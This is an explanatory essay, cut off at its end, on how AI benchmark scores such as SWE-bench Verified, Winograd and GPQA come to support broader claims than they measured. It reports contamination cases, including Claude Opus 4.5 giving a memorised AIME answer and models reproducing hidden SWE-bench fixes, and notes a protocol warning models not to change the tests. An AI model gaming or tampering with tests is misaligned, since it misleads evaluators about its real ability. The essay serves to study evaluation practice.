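# How benchmark results change meaning as later work builds on them, and how reports can record their original scope

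## What a benchmark result says and how its meaning can change

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, faults in computer programs or sentences with an ambiguous word, and the result is usually one number, such as the percentage of tasks that a system got right. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model. Researchers use them to judge whether a method works, forecasters extend them into the future, and journalists and regulators cite them as evidence of what AI can do. These readers often want to answer a different question from the one the benchmark was designed for, so a correct score can come to stand for something that nobody measured.

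An evaluation is any planned test of an AI system, and a benchmark is one kind of evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, where the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school math word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Researchers have to infer the reasoning from the answers because they can't observe it directly. The ability or tendency that a benchmark is meant to measure is called the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. Even if a model got every GSM8K problem right, the claim that it can reason mathematically would still need an argument to support it.

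The protocol is everything besides the tasks that affects a score, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before they start, partly because the definition limits the claims anyone can make from the results. Those limits are the core of a result's intended scope, which consists of the claims, systems, conditions and period for which its authors said it holds.

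A benchmark can also become less informative through saturation or contamination. It is saturated when the best systems score near the ceiling and its scores no longer distinguish them. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Anthropic describes a case of contamination in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Opus 4.5. On a problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model calculated 27,903 + 32,768 = 60,671 but then gave 237, the correct answer. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and found that rephrased questions and official solutions had stayed in the training data despite its filters.

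### The sentence behind "80.9% on SWE-bench Verified"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and reported that it scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-bench, a model receives the code of a real project and a description of a problem with it, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. Verified is a subset of 500 problems. Human engineers checked that each one could be solved, but they missed some faulty ones.

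Anthropic's claim, reported in November 2025, is roughly that Claude Opus 4.5 fixed an average of 80.9% of 500 selected issues from twelve open-source Python projects over five trials. The model ran with extended thinking off and a context window of 200,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), and automated tests determined which issues counted as fixed.

Even this leaves out the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. For an earlier model, Anthropic described a scaffold with a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model worked until it decided it had finished or ran out of context. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how that research group runs the test, describes a prompt that also gives the model its token budget and a warning not to change the tests.

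Small changes to these details can change the score. Anthropic's own figure with extended thinking on is 80.6%. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced a chart in which the model scores 76.8% on the same 500 problems. That result used a high reasoning setting and a common protocol that gives every model only a command line. Willison first named the wrong version of the test and had to correct his post. According to the post, 231 of the 500 problems come from the web framework Django and another 75 from the mathematics library SymPy, so two projects supply 61% of the problems.

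Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts the general point as an equation, which in simplified notation reads:

$$S = f(A;\ \text{setup},\ \text{budget},\ \text{judge}) + e$$

Here *S* is the published score of one model on one version of one benchmark at one date, and *A* is the model's underlying ability at that date, which may really be several abilities. The function *f* is how that version of the test turns ability into a score, given the prompting or agent setup, the computing budget at the time of the test and the judge, and *e* is noise. Costa does not estimate any of these terms, but the equation is useful for listing what can change *S* while *A* stays the same. On this view, a score is a dated observation rather than a property of the model.

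The 80.9% may also describe only those 500 issues, or it may be an estimate for all issues of that kind. If it is an estimate, and the 500 were independent random draws, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. But 231 of them come from one project, so they are not independent, and the margin is probably wider. NIST, the US standards agency, has tried statistical models for this kind of uncertainty on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases these models quantify it more precisely than current techniques do.

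### Four kinds of change

The 80.9% itself is fixed. What a reader can infer from it may still shift, for four different reasons.

The meaning of a benchmark score can change even when the test stays the same, because the tested models change. A score that once put a model ahead of the others may later be average, and when all the models score near the maximum, the benchmark has saturated. Newer models may also reach a given score in a different way, for instance because the answers were in their training data.

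A benchmark's test or protocol can also change while its name stays the same. BrowseComp-Plus, for example, tests research by web search. Anthropic found that the old grading prompt marked some correct answers as wrong, so it wrote a new one and regraded answers that OpenAI's GPT-5 had already given. GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. The new score is presumably more accurate, but anyone who compared it with an older score from the old grader would mistake the effect of the new prompt for almost three points of progress.

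A third kind of change comes entirely from how later writers cite a result. The system card presents 80.9% as a result on one of three variants of a software test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the announcement for customers, refers to "real-world software engineering" and the "best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use". ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* says the score cements the model's place as the state of the art for code generation. A result about repairing twelve Python projects has become one about writing code. The wider claim could well have been true at the time, and Anthropic had other evidence for it, including 76.2% on 300 problems in nine programming languages. But the wider claim depends on that other evidence, and a reader who sees only the 80.9% cannot tell how much of it there was.

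Finally, new problems may show that the tested ability was narrower than its name. This is the hardest of the four to establish, because harder problems lower a score whether or not the ability was narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 1,865 problems from the company Scale AI. Anthropic describes these problems as substantially more difficult, so the lower score does not by itself show that the 80.9% overstated the model's skill. Showing narrowness requires new problems that a system with the named ability ought to solve.

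### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In one well-documented case, researchers reached that conclusion about their own test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if an interrogator, after a long typed conversation, could not tell it from a person. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, objected that this test rewards deception, since programs did well in Turing-style contests through jokes and evasive small talk. They offered a plainer test built from pairs of sentences. The first sentence of one pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what is too big, which is obviously the trophy. The second sentence replaces "big" with "small", and the answer becomes the suitcase. The test is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972.

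A trick that ignores the swapped word, such as always choosing the first noun, gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair, so it gets one wrong. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random, which limits such tricks to 50%. The proposers also wanted their sentences to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test over a large body of text would reveal the answer. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", since racecars and speed often appear together in text.

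Levesque and colleagues gave two versions of what success would show. In the strong version, anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full human sense. They preferred a weaker version, that such a system behaves in a way we would say shows thinking in people. They expected the winner to be a program with explicitly coded knowledge of space, time, emotions and so on, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods over large bodies of text worked better.

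Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, went further and expected a winning system to have enough common sense to support planning, diagnostics, story understanding and narrative writing. They set the prize threshold at 90% or three points below the rate at which human annotators agreed, whichever was higher.

The competition took place once, in 2016, with six entrants. The best score was 58%, so the organisers awarded no prize and held no second round, according to the challenge's web page, New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published books, because paired sentences are slow to write. The true schemas, which are paired sentences, were reserved for the second round, so no entrant was tested on them.

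Three years later language models had more or less passed. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the scores:

| Date | System | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules plus knowledge from web searches | 273 public sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 273 public sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | WNLI, unpublished test sentences | 89.0% |
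| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 273 public sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no fine-tuning | 273 public sentences | 88.3% |

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 are language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text. To resolve a pronoun with one, researchers can replace the pronoun with each candidate noun and compare the probabilities the model assigns. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task, and WinoGrande is a collection of about 44,000 such examples written by paid online workers. In one study of 143 of the public schemas, people scored 92.1%. If that figure is used as the measure of annotator agreement, the threshold for the prize would have been 90%, and the best fine-tuned system scored 90.1%.

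(Even in this small record a version has slipped. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) attaches the 57.1% to the 285-sentence edition of the test, where Kocijan and colleagues give it for the 273-sentence one.)

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three proposers, co-wrote the 2022 paper. The challenge rested on two claims: that a system that solved it would have commonsense knowledge and could reason with it, and that such a system could also act intelligently in Turing's sense. They and their co-authors write that "both turned out to be false".

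Their evidence varies in strength. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by simple word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs more often than trees. This flaw cannot explain the result. A system that scores 90.1% gets about 246 sentences right, and even if those include all 37 easy ones, it still gets 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

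More seriously, performance dropped significantly when Elazar and colleagues tightened the form of the task, the training and the scoring. Kocijan and colleagues concede, though, that this experiment covered only systems trained on the task, which excludes GPT-3. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for it. The benchmark's sentences barely cover large parts of common sense, such as ethics or what one person believes about another's beliefs.

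The problem was mostly that the first claim about what a pass meant had been wrong all along, rather than that the meaning later changed. The proposers wrote about "anything that answers correctly", which includes every possible system, so a single counterexample could refute the claim. No counterexample existed before 2019, so no experiment could have refuted it before then, but an argument could have. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce ingenious tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without advancing understanding. Levesque and colleagues had made the same objection to another test. They wrote that a program trained on an enormous set of distorted digits might read them as well as people do, but that the task would still be too limited to support a general conclusion.

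One defence of the original claim is that perhaps nobody ever ran the test as described. The proposers specified hidden sentences with no answers on the web, while the headline scores come from a public set. But RoBERTa scored 89.0% on the WNLI test sentences, which came from an unpublished collection. This suggests that leaked answers explain at most part of the result.

The other defence is that a pass by the kind of system people were building in 2011 would have meant a great deal. A program with hand-coded knowledge could hardly have reached 90% without a lot of it. This seems right, and to that extent a change in the tested models exposed the narrowness of the test. But this defence supports only a claim about systems of that kind, and the proposers had said that the method did not matter to them.

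In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues found little evidence that language models could reason consistently well with common sense. Their finding was about the models of that time, and it cannot be applied to the models of 2026 without new tests.

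## Arguments about when a score supports a claim beyond its first use

The scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge are undisputed, but they did not support the conclusion people drew from them about common sense. Psychologists and exam designers have argued since at least the 1950s about when a score justifies a broader conclusion, and AI benchmark researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

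### From a valid test to a valid inference

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to AI. The same test can support one inference but not another. For example, an arithmetic exam may predict well who can keep accounts but poorly who can design a bridge.

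Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American exam organisation Educational Testing Service, built a theory on this idea. He defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people take because of it. He described two main flaws a test can have. It may leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores may depend on something outside that construct. The Winograd sentences had both flaws, since they left out large parts of common sense and a few could be solved by word association.

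If Messick is right, a benchmark's validity for one use does not transfer to a new one. Anyone who interprets an old score in a new way needs a new argument for that interpretation, even if the original work was sound.

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that validity belongs to the test itself rather than to an interpretation of its scores. In their view, a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because on either view a reader has to show that the score reflects the named ability. But their view raises the awkward question of whether a single attribute called "reasoning" exists in a language model.

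Michael Kane, writing in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 2013, turned the general idea into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes down each step from the observed performance to the final claim, and then looks for evidence on each step, especially the doubtful ones. Kane wrote about tests for people, but his usual steps also fit the 80.9% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored on SWE-bench Verified:

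- Scoring: the model's change made the tests pass, so it fixed the issue.
- Generalisation: the model fixed 80.9% of these 500 issues, so it would fix about the same share of other issues like them.
- Extrapolation: the model can fix such issues, so it is good at software engineering, which also includes deciding what to build and keeping it running for years.
- Decision: the model is good at software engineering, so a company should give it a certain kind of work.

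Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Engineers can check the scoring by reading the model's changes, and statisticians can estimate the error in the generalisation. Extrapolation is harder, because somebody has to compare scores with results in the work itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. The problem was which aspects of performance the evaluations measured, so adding similar tasks would not fix it.

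### The limits of a finite benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that results on a fixed benchmark cannot be extrapolated to general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly grouped objects and reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

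Their argument starts from how researchers treated a few influential benchmarks. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, came to stand for progress in computer vision, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, for progress in understanding language. Yet each is a limited collection that particular people put together at a particular time, partly from whatever data they could get.

A collection of tasks can represent a general ability only if its makers choose the tasks systematically from everything the ability covers. Nobody has a list of everything that seeing or understanding language covers, so nobody can choose tasks that way or check what is missing. Adding tasks doesn't solve this, because nobody can tell how much the larger collection still leaves out.

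Raji and colleagues conclude that a higher score shows progress on the benchmark's tasks, and that people read it as general progress because of how researchers present it. They think this presentation is harmful because it draws effort towards a few datasets and away from the settings where people will use the systems. They would keep benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks and add other methods, such as audits and the study of individual errors.

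Claims of the kind they criticised continued after 2021. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recalls *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which attributed a form of general intelligence to OpenAI's GPT-4 based on tests that it took to cover core mental abilities, including puzzles, deduction, expert knowledge and games. The results may all be correct, but the paper's authors drew up the list of core abilities themselves.

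A poll of a thousand people can support broad claims about a country of fifty million because pollsters can define the population and draw people from it at random. The maker of a software benchmark could do something similar with, say, all the issues that twelve projects closed in a given year. Nobody can do it with "everything a generally intelligent system could do". The argument by Raji and colleagues depends mainly on this difficulty, not on benchmarks being finite, so it defeats claims about general ability without defeating claims that are merely broad.

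A better reply is that abilities might be correlated. If models that do well on one kind of task nearly always do well on the others, a modest set of tasks could predict performance on the rest, and nobody would need the complete list. But this is a claim about a particular population of models, so researchers would have to check it again when developers began to build models differently, as they did between 2012 and 2019 with the programs tested on the Winograd test.

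### GPQA scores and general reasoning

Salaudeen and colleagues share much of this criticism but ask the more practical question of which claims an imperfect benchmark supports. They distinguish a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. For example, accuracy on a certain textbook's questions is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what researchers measured.

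They look for five kinds of support. Content validity concerns whether the test covers the relevant material. External validity concerns whether the result holds in other settings. Criterion validity concerns whether the score predicts an outcome or agrees with an accepted standard. Construct validity concerns whether the score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score.

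Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be "Google-proof". Its creators reported that people with or studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got about 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with free use of the web. Developers have used GPQA as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning", and Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce an example from a developer's release. They then take claims of increasing breadth and compare each with the evidence that GPQA's creators published:

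| Claim about a high-scoring model | Support from GPQA | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences | Experts wrote the questions and clearly outperform non-experts on them | A map of the topics covered; results on other science tests and question formats |
| It can answer graduate-level science questions more generally | Human experts' scores provide an outside standard | Correlation with real graduate exams; proof that the score predicts later performance |
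| It has general reasoning ability | Success on structured questions suggests some reasoning | Agreement with other tests of reasoning; a way to separate reasoning from knowledge and memory |

The first claim is close to what the benchmark measured, so the missing evidence is easy to describe and fairly easy to collect. The claim about general reasoning needs a different kind of work, because a model could score well by reasoning, by knowing a great deal of science or by remembering similar questions, and the number of right answers can't distinguish these. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) finds the same problem more widely: benchmarks with "reasoning" in their description often measure only whether the final answer is correct.

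Cronbach and Meehl proposed connecting scores to constructs through a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to each other and to things that people can observe. Psychologists have drawn such maps for human intelligence, linking individual tests to abilities such as working memory, and those abilities to a general factor. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI has no explicit map of this kind. If a company cites GPQA as a reason to trust a model with medical diagnosis, it assumes that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. Even if these links hold in doctors, they may not hold in a language model.

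Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that the problem starts before anyone writes a question. Social scientists start with a loose background concept, define it explicitly, and only then build an instrument and take measurements. Machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. Without a recorded definition of reasoning, nobody can say which parts of it GPQA leaves out.

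Salaudeen and colleagues allow that a score may be useful even when the construct behind it is vague. If scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, reliably predicted accuracy on textbook linear algebra, a user who cared only about linear algebra could rely on them without a theory of mathematical reasoning. This seems right, and it is probably the most useful part of the framework, since many users care about an outcome rather than a construct. But the prediction has to be tested. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the step from the Olympiad to linear algebra reasonable because the two share techniques, but Olympiad problems come from school mathematics and rarely need linear algebra, so the step may be less safe than it looks.

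The framework does not settle every case. The paper describes its own ratings as subjective, and two careful readers could disagree about whether the evidence for a claim is reasonable or calls for caution. Their disagreement would at least be about a specific claim and a stated gap in the evidence.

### Promotion by later users

A developer that publishes a GPQA score under the heading "reasoning" is itself making a broader claim from the score. In other cases the first authors are careful and somebody else makes the broader claim later. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, gives conditions for this second kind of failure. The paper is mainly about AI-written work in the humanities. In its opening example, every citation in a historical report is genuine and every factual check succeeds, but the report takes its central causal judgement from another scholar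 without examining the evidence against it. If an institution then registers the report as an established interpretation, it asserts something that none of the checks tested, even though each check was correct.

Jing calls this "standing substitution". It occurs when all of the following are true:

1. The original evaluation was genuine and valid.
2. The later claim is stronger than what the evaluation established.
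3. The later claim relies on the evaluation as its main support.
4. Nobody has added new support in proportion to the stronger claim.
5. The original limits, including the conditions for downgrading the result, no longer restrain the later claim.

Jing draws a parallel with software testing. A program that passes its tests has met certain criteria on certain inputs. This does not show that the program is correct in every case, that it is safe to deploy, or that whoever wrote it has a stable ability to engineer software. A later writer may still legitimately make any of these claims after adding new material, independent review and an argument that connects the old result to the new claim.

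The conditions are useful because they exclude many cases. A score inflated by contamination fails the first condition, so the remedy is to correct the score. The conditions also exclude the Winograd challenge, because its proposers made the excessive claim themselves before any system had taken the test. ITPro's claim about code generation comes closer to meeting the conditions, since it is broader than the test result and is based on the score.

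Anthropic's own "best model in the world for coding" claim is harder to classify, because the company also had results in other programming languages. Under the fourth condition, the classification depends on whether those results were enough, and Jing offers no way to calculate this. Kane's steps help by showing which inference the added evidence has to cover. Results in other languages help support the generalisation beyond Python, but do much less to support the extrapolation from repairing programs to designing them.

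In *Science in Action* (1987), the sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a statement is neither fact nor fiction when it is first published, and that later users decide which it becomes, partly by the sentences they build around it. One of his examples is a statement that new Soviet missiles are accurate to 100 metres. A writer can take this as settled and conclude that America needs a new weapon system. Another writer can lead readers back to the statement's origin, for instance by saying that supporters of the weapon system leaked it. Similarly, one article might base a purchasing recommendation on an AI score, while another discusses the prompt and the number of trials.

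Latour argues that a statement becomes a fact as people stop mentioning the circumstances in which it was produced. This challenges Jing, because it means that successful science regularly meets the fifth condition. Hardly anybody who cites the boiling point of a liquid, for example, describes the thermometer. The difference between good and bad cases must then lie mainly in the fourth condition. Only in the good cases did other people test the statement in new circumstances before the original ones stopped being mentioned.

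Latour's thesis also has a limit when applied to benchmarks. Later users decide whether people treat "this model can code" as a fact, but not how many of the 500 issues the model fixed or how many it will fix next week. Latour might answer that such results count only once people accept them, and he did warn against using nature to explain how a controversy ended. That may be a sensible rule for a sociologist studying a dispute as it happens, but the next set of test results is still the better guide for someone choosing a model.

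### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Most of the arguments so far concern what scores cannot support, but the computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied why benchmarks have worked remarkably well in driving progress despite their flaws. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable.

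His answer depends largely on rankings. A benchmark's ranking of models may still be informative when its absolute scores are misleading. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other programs on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the field turned to deep learning. That decision required only that the winning method really be better, not that anybody believe ImageNet measured "seeing" or that an accuracy figure would hold for photographs from elsewhere.

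The equation from Costa shows when this works. Leave out the noise and suppose that each model's score is *S* = *f*(*A*), where *A* is its ability. If *f* is the same for all models and always rises with *A*, then

$$S_1 > S_2 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad A_1 > A_2,$$

whatever the shape of *f*. Suppose, for example, that a faulty grader rejects a tenth of all correct answers. A model that deserves 80% gets 72%, and one that deserves 70% gets 63%. Both scores are wrong but the order is right. Now suppose that the weaker model's training data contained the answers to a third of the problems it would otherwise have failed. It gets 72% as well, and the ranking no longer shows which model is better. The errors have to affect all models alike, and contamination usually doesn't.

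Salaudeen and colleagues accept a version of the defence. They cite evidence, some of it from Hardt's own work, that when a new architecture or training procedure raises scores on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new tasks too. Other researchers have directly tested how well individual models keep their ranking when the problems change.

If rankings do hold up, Hardt's argument supports the claims that one method improves on another for a certain kind of task, and that a certain model led its competitors at a certain date under a common protocol. It may also be enough for a researcher deciding what to try next. It doesn't support claims that depend on the score itself, such as "fixes four issues in five" or "as good as an expert". The best model in a ranking may still be too unreliable for a hospital, and the safest may still be dangerous. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article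 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A regulator who classifies models this way needs to know how much risk a score indicates, which a ranking can't show.

A ranking on one ability also does not carry over to another, so if *A* is really several abilities, a model may lead in one and lag in the rest.

### Famous problems as a proxy for understanding

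The most public recent dispute about what a test result shows concerns a mathematics problem rather than an ordinary benchmark. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. Three days after the announcement, Tao posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

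The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using these problems as a benchmark. They write that famous problems used to serve as landmarks, and that a solution was a certain sign of new insights and methods, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. Solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that mass-producing solutions will damage the pursuit of understanding that the proxy was supposed to track.

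This argument contains two claims of different strength. The first is that a solution no longer reliably indicates understanding, and events soon supported it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. An attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge himself considered it unreadable. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

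The Riemann hypothesis is true, and the computer check supports that claim about as directly as any evidence could. But the further inference from "solved" to "understood" failed. That inference used to be safe because the only available solvers were people, who could hardly find such a proof without new ideas. As with the Winograd sentences, it depended on the kind of solver. People may still come to understand the proof, and the Fields medallist James Maynard expects that it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once they properly do.

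The second claim, that the race does harm, depends more on argument and prediction. Tao said in an October lecture, described in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that further blind optimisation of problem-solving alone now actively harms the long-term health of mathematics. Critics reply that mathematicians set up this optimisation themselves. M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), notes that departments count papers and hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. A petition warns that mathematicians may be forced to abandon projects when an AI system proves the result first, and Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, asks who would force them. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations" comparable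 to the credit for new proofs.

These critics have a good case about who should act, but they largely accept that proofs are a proxy. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in the other response Proofs and Prompts published, goes further and argues that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. This shows that mathematicians can use results nobody fully grasps, but not that solving a problem still indicates understanding.

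In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a medallist, disputes that understanding is the primary goal for everyone. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems mainly as a means to understanding to those who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He counts himself among the many mathematicians whose temperament seems wrong by the declaration's standard.

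If Gowers is right, a solved problem was never just a proxy. The Lean proof fully answers the question for a mathematician who wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but so far it explains almost nothing about why. Gowers still agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and people who love solving problems have their own reasons to mind when a machine solves them first.

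## Case record: a coding benchmark, its replacement and a withdrawn recommendation

A lab at Princeton released SWE-bench in 2023 to test whether language models could fix faults in real software. The benchmark uses issues (bug reports or requests for changes) that the developers of twelve open-source Python projects had already resolved on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model is given an issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests that grade its work. It gets credit only if every test passes. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The others pass before and after the fix, and show whether the model has broken anything else.

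At this stage a score meant the share of old issues that a system could resolve, as judged by the project's own tests. The best systems scored 20% in August 2024. Most of the later trouble arose because the developers had written those tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion, and never intended them for grading other people's solutions.

### A measure of risk

OpenAI became interested in SWE-bench because of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks from its own models. One of those risks was a model acting autonomously, and the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the framework's Medium risk level. A high score was therefore a warning sign, and impossible tasks in the benchmark would lower the score and make a model look safer than it was. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as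 the reason for cleaning up the benchmark.

In one of its examples, an issue reports that a setting in the scikit-learn library has no effect. To pass, the model's fix has to display a warning with the exact wording the developers settled on in a discussion the model can't see.

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI picked 500 of these, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the rise came from the new set having more easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

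OpenAI said at the time that other evaluations had to supplement Verified, because models had probably seen the public code in training and the benchmark covered only a narrow part of the Medium risk level. The tasks were also mostly small. The reviewers estimated that a developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500, and more than an hour for only 45.

### A standard figure in model launches

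Scores on Verified became a standard part of announcements of new models, where a high score was a selling point. Readers could easily take a score as the share of real programming work that a model could do.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested one version of this reading in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the twelve projects, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the approval rate for the AI fixes was still about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not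 have been accepted. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better. But for the models tested, passing the tests clearly didn't mean that a maintainer would accept the code.

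### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in the tests or the description, which made those tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

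According to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two of the OpenAI staff involved, 49 tasks had tests that were too narrow. One of them comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's program diagrams to take account of type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers created as part of their fix, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem without using that name fails because the test file can't load.

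Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for things the description left out. One comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a developer fixed three issues with one change to a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue described and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also looked for memorised answers after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, although the issue doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the correct suggestion that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1.

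For a broader check, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task with its solution and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the three models revealed, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

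The probe establishes that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained from it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) warns that claims of contamination often conflate separate questions, such as whether solutions were available for training and whether a model could reach them during the test. Its audit, which included Verified, found broad susceptibility but fewer confirmed incidents.

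OpenAI went further and concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting the score, asked other developers to stop too, and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed.

### What 82 flawed tasks do to a score

The 59.4% applies to the 138 selected tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) converts it into a share of the whole benchmark:

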